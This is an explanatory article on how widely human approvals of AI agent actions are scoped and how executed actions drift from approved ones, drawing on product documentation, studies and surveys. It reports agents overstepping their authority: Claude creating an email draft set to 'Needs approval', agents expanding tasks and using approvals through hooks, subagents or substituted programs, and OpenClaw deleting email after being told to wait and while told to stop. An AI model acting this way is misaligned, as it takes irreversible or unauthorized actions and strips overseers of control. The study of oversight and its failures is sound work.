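# How narrowly human approval of AI agent actions should be scoped

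## What does a person authorize when approving an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf. People use agents to write programs, answer mail, keep records and pay bills. Some of these actions are expensive or irreversible, so many agents ask a person for consent before taking them. That person, the approver, may be the user who set the task or the operator who runs the system. One approval can cover a single payment, a kind of payment, a whole job, or everything the agent does before a deadline, and existing products offer versions of all of these. The scope matters because the approver agrees once, based on what they can see at the time, while the agent acts on that agreement later and perhaps many times.

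### From proposal to action

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which is a request to one program with its arguments filled in, such as "send this file to this address". The model only produces text, so it cannot carry out the call itself. The software around it, called the harness, checks the call against stored rules and then blocks it, lets it through or sends it to the approver. Once the tool has run, the harness adds the result to the record, and the model writes its next call.

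Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates the middle of this loop. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, which are stored instructions that let matching actions run without a prompt. The first match decides, so a ban on every command that starts with `aws` also blocks a harmless `aws s3 ls` that the user has separately allowed. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules, not the model. A sentence typed into the task ("never touch the backups") influences what the model tries but doesn't change what the program allows. Anthropic also notes that in its kit for developers who build their own agents, the harness checks allow rules before it runs the function that would consult a person. With a few exceptions, then, nobody is asked about a call that matches an allow rule.

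### Ability, permission and authorization

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account, and the office manager tells the agent to pay March's supplier invoices. The bank login gives the agent the ability to pay anyone any sum in the account. Permission is what the software allows, perhaps only payments up to 2,000 euros. Authorization is what the manager agreed to, presumably to pay genuine invoices that are due and unpaid. A payment of 900 euros on a forged invoice is within the agent's ability and permission, but the manager did not authorize it.

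Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has separate layers for ability and permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a sandbox enforced by the operating system limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, while an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Changing one layer can leave the other unchanged. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that a stricter setting for a connected app does not disconnect the app or withdraw access the user has already given through the app's provider.

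What a person authorizes by approving an action depends on what they understood. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found an example when they tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They connected the Claude chatbot to a Gmail account, set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval" and asked for an email. Claude created the draft without asking for approval, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not needing it. When they asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Arguably, they had authorized the draft by asking for it. But they had also chosen a setting that plainly means a person sees each such action first, and the software did not apply it that way.

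An agent can also exceed its authorization without any fault in the harness. *Overreach* is an action outside the task or authority that the agent received, whether or not harm follows. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a capable agent that oversteps while trying to do a good job. Each step looks reasonable, but together the steps go beyond what was authorized. The agent might read more data than the task covers, use a tool for a new purpose, affect other people or things, or extend the task in time, as when it schedules follow-ups to a one-off task. The invoice agent might notice that a supplier's April bill has arrived early, pay that as well, and then set up a monthly payment to save work, whereas a helpful clerk with the same idea would probably ask first.

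### Four approvals for one job

The agent's first proposed call is a payment of 1,840 euros to one supplier for one invoice. The manager could answer it in at least four ways:

- Pay 1,840 euros to this supplier for this invoice.
- Pay suppliers on the company's list, up to 2,000 euros each.
- Settle the March invoices.
- Make any payment until Friday at 18:00.

An exact-action approval is consent to one fully specified tool call, and it can be used only once. If a person approves "Pay 1,840 euros to this supplier for this invoice," the agent cannot pay more or pay twice, and it must make a new request for the next invoice.

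The rule about listed suppliers is a class approval, which covers every action that fits a rule. A harness can apply it mechanically by looking up the payee and comparing the amount with the limit. But the rule does not require an invoice, so it also permits a payment to a listed supplier to whom the company owes nothing. The phrase "up to 2,000 euros each" is also ambiguous, since it could limit each payment or each supplier's total. If it limits only each payment, the agent may send the same supplier 2,000 euros five times.

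"Settle the March invoices" is a goal approval, which means the manager consents to an outcome and leaves the steps to the agent. It comes closest to what the manager wants, and it covers the one invoice for 3,100 euros that the class rule would stop. It is also the hardest kind of approval to enforce, because payee and amount alone cannot show whether a disputed or duplicate bill is part of the job. In practice, the model whose actions the approval was meant to limit often makes that judgment.

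The permission to make any payment until Friday is limited by a time window, the period during which an approval holds. Enforcing it only requires checking the time. The agent may pay invoices, salaries or someone the approver doesn't know until the deadline, but after that it may not pay even the invoice that prompted the request for approval.

### A grant as a set of actions

An approval gives the agent a *grant*, the set of actions it may now take without asking again. A grant *G* is a subset of *A*, the set of all tool calls the agent could make, each complete with payee, amount, invoice number and time. The harness should run a call *a* without a prompt exactly when *a* ∈ *G*. A grant *G*₁ is narrower than *G*₂ when *G*₁ ⊂ *G*₂, meaning that *G*₂ contains every action in *G*₁ and at least one more. A grant's *width* is how much it covers, in actions, resources, recipients, amounts, number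 of uses and time.

Under this definition, some intuitive rankings fail. The exact payment is narrower than the class rule if the supplier is on the list, since 1,840 is less than 2,000. But it is not necessarily narrower than "any payment until Friday at 18:00", because an approval for one invoice with no expiry date still permits the payment on the following Monday, after the other approval has expired. The class rule and the goal cannot be ranked either, because each permits a payment that the other does not. The goal covers the 3,100-euro invoice, and the class rule covers a payment to a listed supplier who sent no bill in March. So asking which of two approvals is narrower often makes no sense until someone has specified every dimension of both.

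Designers can combine the four kinds. "Pay listed suppliers up to 2,000 euros each, for March invoices only, until Friday at 18:00" authorizes the intersection of three sets of actions, and each added condition can only shrink it. Successive approvals instead form a union, which grows with each "yes" the software remembers until somebody removes part of it.

A plain set of permitted calls cannot limit how many times an approval is used. For an approval to cover only one payment, the first payment has to use it up, which requires a counter or an approval defined over whole sequences of calls. Whether a call is permitted can also depend on circumstances that a plain set leaves out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a one-use approval bound to the circumstances in which the approver gave it. If someone approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval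 no longer authorizes the payment.

When a person approves one concrete action, the harness must check that the action executed is the one approved. When a person approves a rule with a pattern in it, *Approval Laundering* (2026) notes that they agree before any literal command exists, so there is nothing yet to compare. The harness must store the approval and check that each later call is in the set of actions the rule allows. An error in either check can produce *drift*, a difference between what the person approved and what the agent does.

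### What current products offer

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause to ask a person for approval. Most ask about a single command or call. Devin, a programming agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code changes. Approvers can most commonly answer yes or no, with an option to remember the choice, though LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets them edit the arguments before agreeing. The review found that the most informative material, plans and line-by-line comparisons of file changes, accompanies the rarer kinds of approval. The more common request to approve one command usually shows the raw command, and some products show less.

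The current documentation specifies more exactly how much each answer authorizes. The choices below come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* for its browser agent, OpenAI (2026) for Codex, and OpenAI's documentation for apps connected to ChatGPT. A session is one continuous conversation with the agent.

| Answer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
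|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "Yes" | The command on display | One use |
| Claude Code: "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | Every command that starts with `npm test`, which runs a program's tests | Future sessions in the same code repository |
| Claude Code: allow file changes for the session | File changes | Until the session ends |
| Codex: approve the type of action | Actions of that type | The session |
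| ChatGPT: "Allow low-risk actions" | This action, and later low-risk ones through the same connected account | No fixed end |
| ChatGPT: "Always allow" | Supported actions through the connected account | No fixed end |
| Claude in Chrome: "Always allow actions on this site" | Actions on one website, except downloads, sensitive entries and new authorizations | Until the user revokes it |

Nearly every row combines a class of actions with a period of time. Similar-looking answers in the same product can last for very different times. In Claude Code, a remembered command survives into future sessions, while a remembered permission to change files does not. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Anthropic's principle here is sound because the approver can at least see the whole rule. Users cannot authorize some actions at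 all. Claude in Chrome may not make purchases or financial transactions even with the user's permission, so it could not pay the supplier.

Approving a plan authorizes different things in different products. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, the plan names the websites the agent may use and the approach it will take, and the agent must ask before it departs from either. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user who accepts a plan also chooses how the session continues, with automatic review or manual approval of each edit. That choice, more than the steps in the plan, determines which tool calls then run without a prompt.

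Automatic review hands the decision to a second model. Wang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but products have changed quickly since. In recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic has made automatic review the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In Codex it is optional. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox keeps its limits and only the reviewer of requests to cross them changes. That is accurate about the sandbox, but for the approver the practical effect resembles a wide grant, because the person agrees in advance to whatever the reviewer will pass and nobody can list those actions beforehand. OpenAI's override for refused actions is much narrower. It covers one retry of the exact action the reviewer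 refused, and the reviewer may refuse it again.

Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six let users write rules in ordinary language and five offer a fixed menu like a phone's "always", "once" or "never". Another five ask the user for no rule and predict the permissions from the request and its context, which leaves it unclear in what sense the user authorized them. The commercial agents varied less, and tended either to prompt users frequently or to make automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode offered no way to approve actions in advance, but OpenAI's help page now lists several.

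Taking permission back is harder than giving it. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing an agent's scope at all, and they call the steady growth in scope from remembered approvals "scope creep". Claude Code's current settings let a user delete a rule while the agent is working, but the user has to remember that the rule exists.

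### Too wide or too often

Broad approval covers actions that nobody considered, but narrow approval has to be renewed constantly. Wang and colleagues estimate that one programming task, such as restructuring an application's login code, can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code. A ChatGPT user who keeps project records in the app Notion complains about repeated prompts in a forum post, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*. The user approves every update anyway, and asks OpenAI for intermediate options: approval for one specific action, for selected pages, or for bulk changes over the next 30 minutes.

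Users who cannot approve a moderately broad range of actions tend to approve a very broad one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frequent requests push Codex users to switch off the limits altogether or to write overly broad rules. They found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Python is a general programming language, so a rule that looks like a class approval for one tool permits almost anything the user's computer can do.

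If the company has forty March invoices, exact approval requires forty requests, and by the thirtieth the manager may no longer be reading them closely. Approving "any payment until Friday at 18:00" takes only one request, but it also covers a forged invoice that arrives on Thursday.

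## How can the action carried out differ from the one approved?

Narrowing an approval helps only if the agent then does what the approver agreed to. Even without an attacker or a disobedient model, an agent can run exactly the command a person approved and still change a file that person didn't have in mind, because of how someone had set up the computer.

### A test for drift

Yang Wang, a researcher at Fudan University, sets out a two-part test in *Approval Laundering*. It looks at the call the agent makes and, separately, at what that call does. *G* is the grant, as before. Let *σ* stand for the state of the computer when the harness runs a call *a*, including any automatic scripts and the program that each command name refers to. *E*(*a*, *σ*) is everything the call reads or changes, directly or through other programs it starts. *P*(*a*) is the set of effects that the approval permits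 for that call. When the harness runs *a* without asking again, drift has occurred if

*a* ∉ *G* or *E*(*a*, *σ*) ⊈ *P*(*a*).

The agent's call can fall outside the grant, or it can fall within the grant but have effects that the approval does not permit. Suppose the office manager has approved a payment of 1,840 euros to one supplier. If the agent pays 2,840 euros, the call is outside the grant. If the agent pays 1,840 euros and the accounting system automatically reorders the same goods whenever an invoice clears, the payment is within the grant, but the manager did not approve the reorder.

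A call's effects are harder to check than the call itself. The harness receives the same payment call whether or not a reorder follows, so checking the payee and amount more closely would not reveal the reorder.

An agent that does less than the person approved will still pass this test. *Beyond Approved Actions* applies a stricter standard that requires the actual changes to match the approved ones exactly, so a missing record counts as much as an extra one. It also has a category for outcomes that nobody can establish yet. If the agent sends a payment and the bank's reply gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the money has moved, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. The stricter standard is closer to what an approver expects, since the manager does want the supplier to get the money. But excess matters more for deciding how wide an approval should be, because a narrower approval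 doesn't stop the agent from leaving work undone.

### The commit with an extra file

Yang Wang's main example involves git, a program that records the history of a software project. A *commit* saves a set of changes to that history, and the programmer normally selects which changes to include. In the test, Claude Code had permission to run one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the selected changes under the label "wip" (work in progress). The project also had a hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit. This hook selected every changed file, a common convention, and so included scratch notes with an edit that the programmer had not selected.

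The task was ordinary, and no attacker had planted instructions. The unselected edit went into the commit in nine of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26 to 66%). In eight of those nine, the agent issued exactly the approved command. In the other, it added a harmless request for the project's status, which Claude Code also allowed.

The remaining 11 runs make the 45% harder to interpret. In ten of them the agent tried a narrower commit, for example one naming only the source file. Claude Code blocked these commands because they did not match the approved text, and it did not check what they would do. In the last run the agent never attempted a commit. Every commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% mostly measures how often the agent used the approved wording.

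Whether the extra file counts as drift depends on what the approval permitted. *Approval Laundering* uses the rule that an approval permits what its text names or directly produces, and the text of this command doesn't mention the hook. A programmer who recently wrote the hook might object that the commit obviously includes everything, but someone new to the project probably wouldn't know the hook existed. Making the approval narrower would not resolve the disagreement, because it already covered only one exact command.

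### What else can change

Side effects can also come from a wider approval. In another of Yang Wang's tests, Claude Code could run any command that began with `npm run test`. In all 20 runs, the project's test script read a file that the rule did not name. Database triggers, which are stored instructions that run automatically when a record changes, can cause the same problem. In experiments for *Beyond Approved Actions*, rules that checked each command before it ran blocked all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command, but allowed all nine in which a trigger added a hidden record.

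The arguments of a call can also change, as when an agent pays a different amount or pays someone else. The status request added to the commit is a mild case. The approval covered one complete command and allowed no additions, so under the test the longer command falls outside it. Yang Wang found that in 19 of the 20 commit runs, Claude Code ran at least one command that did not fit the approval, such as a preparatory status check. The published rates leave these out and count only one violation chosen in advance for each test.

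An approval can also last longer than intended. The blocked vendor in the previous section is an example, since the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. Yang Wang tested whether an allow rule stored in an earlier session would still work in a new one, and it did in all 20 runs. Whether this counts as drift is debatable. Yang Wang stipulates that an approval ends with its session unless the product's settings explicitly extend it. But Claude Code offers "don't ask again" for future sessions, so for a user who chooses that option, the rule is working as described. The test also simulated the earlier session by writing the rule into the settings beforehand, so it didn't involve a real approval.

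A different agent may use the approval. Many programming agents can hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own conversation. In 18 of 19 runs, a subagent ran a script that only the main session had approval to run. Here too the approver might not mind, because the prompt had told the main agent to delegate that script. The larger concern is that Claude Code did not check which agent was calling when it matched calls to allow rules, so a subagent that nobody had asked for could presumably have used the approval as well.

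The tool may change while the approval stays the same. In one test of Claude Code, the agent had approval to fetch pages from one website with a dedicated tool, and the task led it to try a different address through the command line. The harness refused in all 19 runs. But when the approved command name referred to a different program from the one the approver would expect, the harness ran the substitute in all 20 runs, because it checked only the name. In one of these runs, the model declined to write anything because it reasoned that it should not use its permission to read as a way to write, although the substitute program had already written to a file when the model used it to read.

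Finally, the text shown to the approver can differ from the action. The two-part test does not cover this, because the agent may stay within the grant even if the person misunderstood it. Claude Code's model writes a short description for each command. In two of 20 runs, the description left out the name of the file the command touched. Such omissions are only a rough measure of misleading descriptions, since a description can name the file and still give a false idea of what will happen to it. Yang Wang did not test whether readers were misled.

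The table gives the results from *Approval Laundering* together.

| What changed | Runs with drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Side effects of an approved test command | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| The session | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| The agent using the approval | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| The tool, with a different tool name | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
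| The program behind the same command name | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| The description shown to the approver | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

These figures cover one version of Claude Code, running one model, in projects that Yang Wang had prepared so that drift could happen. In some tests, the preparation nearly decides the outcome. If a project's test script always reads a certain file, a result of 20 out of 20 shows that the harness doesn't prevent it, but not how common such scripts are in real projects. The runs were also not fully independent, because in all 138 Claude Code loaded extra instructions from plugins and a summary of a previous session.

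The scoring also had to be corrected, because it counted a run as safe if the harness had refused any call, even when an earlier call had already read the protected file. The correction raised the result for the test command from 16 to 20 of 20. Yang Wang then tried to repeat the work on Codex, but in the mode that other programs can control, Codex did not seem to ask about individual calls, so there was no approved action to compare with the executed one.

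So the percentages are weak evidence of how often drift occurs, but better evidence of where checks miss it. A check that compares the call with the approval can catch a wrong session or agent if the harness records those details, but it cannot catch a hook that changes what the approved command does.

### What users complain about

Ordinary users notice when an agent does something they didn't want, though they rarely examine hooks and session records. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. The model found 4,367 such posts, containing 6,623 separate failures, and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

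Several of the categories bear on approval:

| Failure | Share of the 6,623 reports |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or approved course | 11.5% |
| Expanding the task beyond what the user sanctioned | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without needed permission | 4.2% |
| Asking when the agent should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Departing from an approved plan is drift in the ordinary sense. Expanding the task is overreach, which may happen when the user has approved nothing beyond the original request. In one of the study's examples, a user wanted the agent only to advise, but it started rewriting the text.

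These percentages are shares of reported failures, so the 7.5% does not measure how often agents exceed the task across all jobs. Nobody knows how many jobs these users delegated without incident. People also tend to post about unusual or infuriating failures, and they may not mention or notice a small unwanted change. The communities are mostly about programming. In a validation sample, the language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified, though it was usually right about the ones it found.

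Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent agent users to compare the failures people report with those they experience. Participants read concrete scenarios and said whether they had experienced each failure. The ranking of failures by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking by Reddit reports (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Excessive flattery made up 1.3% of the Reddit reports, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Participants also tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated acting without needed permission as both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, complaints undercount the most serious departures from what users approved.

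Reports of agents expanding the task or acting without permission together outnumber reports of needless asking by more than nine to one, but the count may miss some needless asking. The study looked for bad decisions by the agent and excluded complaints about the product's interface, so it might not include a user annoyed by a permission prompt that the harness produces automatically. Participants rated needless asking as much less severe than most other failures, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale, but that rating concerns a single described incident, and the burden of prompts grows as they are repeated.

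### An instruction that got lost

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and told it to confirm before acting. The agent had worked as she wanted on a small test inbox, but when she gave it her real one, it began deleting messages without confirming. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

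Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account on his weblog and describes her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Over about three minutes, she sent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept running commands. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. When the record of a session grows too long for the model to handle, the software replaces it with a summary. The summary omitted her instruction.

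The evidence for this case is Yue's own account and her screenshot, and the extent of the loss is unclear. A speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. Yue had authorized only suggestions, but the software also permitted deletions. Only a sentence in the model's record prevented them, and the software rewrote that record.

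Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message that did not authorize any deletion, such as "continue", and the agent deleted email in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The change from zero is hard to dismiss, although the sessions combined 20 random starting points with five messages and so amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

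Repeating the limit right after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. So losing the limit during compaction explains only part of the problem. A model can also fail to follow a limit that is still in its context.

Compaction, or summarizing a session, seems to lose mostly the user's limits. Programs that do it aim to keep the work going, so they preserve the task and the next steps. On average, the summaries that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of the limits the researchers had inserted. In a further test with 126 limits from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same imbalance in real sessions with programming agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In a separate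 test with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Over a long job, an agent can therefore keep the goal but lose the conditions the user attached to it, and so treat more actions as allowed.

Keeping the limits in a separate list works much better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to pick limits out of the user's messages and attach them to each new summary. The list retained more than 90% of the limits. When asked to choose between an action that respected a limit and one that broke it, the main model chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. But the list is still text, and the model may not follow it.

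A rule in the harness that requires approval for every deletion still applies if the summary leaves it out, but it works only if the harness can detect deletions. Yue's agent was using terminal commands, so a rule that covered only a dedicated "delete email" tool would not have stopped it.

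## What does asking again cost, and do people still read the requests?

Requiring approval for every deletion would have protected Yue's inbox only if she had read the requests, and a large inbox could produce hundreds. Narrow approvals generally mean more requests, and each one takes some of the approver's time, can leave the agent idle, and may make the approver less attentive to the next.

### Time, waiting and attention

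Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. With an ordinary prompt, which briefly described the action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. At that pace the office manager would spend about 11 minutes on forty invoices, not counting the time it takes to stop other work and get back to it. Those interruptions probably matter more when the requests arrive one by one. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a software practitioner who said that asking defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

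Fewer prompts do not always save time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably reduce total time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

How long the agent sits idle depends mostly on when the approver notices the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. If a manager goes home at 18:00 and the agent asks about an invoice at 18:05, a decision that takes 16 seconds holds up the job until morning. The manager could watch the agent instead, but that takes attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that an agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so a person who turns to other work has two things to monitor.

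*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests. A harmless request can therefore make the approver more likely to miss a harmful one later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that approvers are trying to get their own work done, so they judge the agent's steps while thinking about something else.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of fatigue. A reviewer who has already handled *ℓ* requests catches a dangerous one with probability

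*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention starts to fall. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 70% after forty requests, and only 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions by programming agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge, with an automatic scorer deciding which ones the reviewer saw. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

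In this model, asking more often makes the system less safe. But Turan assumed the shape of the curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the result shows only that fatigue could outweigh the benefit of extra checks.

### How often agents ask and people agree

Kiro is a programming agent from Amazon. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls had to wait for a user's permission, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. For every 1,000 tool calls, then, users answered about 158 requests and refused about five.

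Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The two figures may cover different users and kinds of prompt, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less careful. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval.

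Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show it alone. Let *p* be the share of requests that deserve a refusal, *m* the share of those that the user approves anyway, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

*a* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*.

If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect approver approves 97%. If 10% should be refused and the user never refuses an acceptable request, a 97% approval rate means the user misses 70% of the bad ones. In the Codex sample, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99%, and fatigue can't explain that rate because the reviewer is software. Most requests are probably harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them.

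Surveys show more directly, though less reliably, how people read requests. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This habit forms over months, unlike tiredness within one session, but both lead to less reading.

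People also read some requests more closely than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

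Skimming routine requests is a sensible way to save attention if the prompt shows the danger, but often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like an ordinary installation step but runs whatever the file contains.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approvals. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes still often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents.

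Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on what they said about themselves. People may overstate how carefully they read, so they could well be reading less carefully than the surveys suggest. Neither survey measured whether attention falls from one request to the next.

### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Researchers studied the same problem on phones and in web browsers long before AI agents. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android asked for broad approval only once per app, so asking rarely is not enough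 to make people read.

Browser warnings did better in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which used data on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser could not verify a secure connection, they continued past a third of the warnings in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and how a browser presents one seems to matter a great deal. But a browser shows a malware warning because it has found something suspicious, whereas an agent's permission prompt usually appears when nothing is wrong, which gives people less reason to take the next one seriously.

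In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used protected resources, such as location data, on the phones of 36 people who had already accepted the apps' permissions. They collected 27 million data points. At least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. The one-time approval was too broad for these users, but the apps made so many requests that asking about each one would have made the phones unusable.

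### One dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers can test whether people read permission requests by inserting one that should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

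The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a second model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports 800 commands that the reviewer blocked and a tester approved, and six where it was the other way round. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
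| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a human and the automatic reviewer had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automatic reviewer alone, so human approval added almost nothing in this setting. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the automatic reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, so it did not score well just by blocking everything.

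The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not give group sizes for the two rates or say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start.

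Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, far more than these testers did. Showing fewer prompts might bring people back to catching about 17%, but it would not make them reliable. The testers may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened.

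The testers had little reason to care, since they had no project of their own at stake and could reasonably assume that the vendor could replace anything they broke. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who would approve a deletion there might refuse it on a computer holding years of work. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, but they may have thought the vendor was judging their coding. People have caught considerably more in other experiments, including the one by Hossain and colleagues, where volunteers with an ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

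It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, reproduced in Willison's weblog entry about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them "paid developers". A tester who doesn't know what a command does may approve it even after reading the whole request.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review as the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. The company chose the commands, the comparison and which results to publish. Willison accepts that people tire of confirmation requests and that automatic review is better than constant approval. He asks for more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that automatic review withstands instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file.

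The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss entirely because of these doubts. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so in their own work.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only sessions from users who allow the company to analyze their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's working database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

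Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session its system flags. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flags 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. The published rates would then give about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with automatic review, so automatic review would have more harmful sessions despite its lower published rate.

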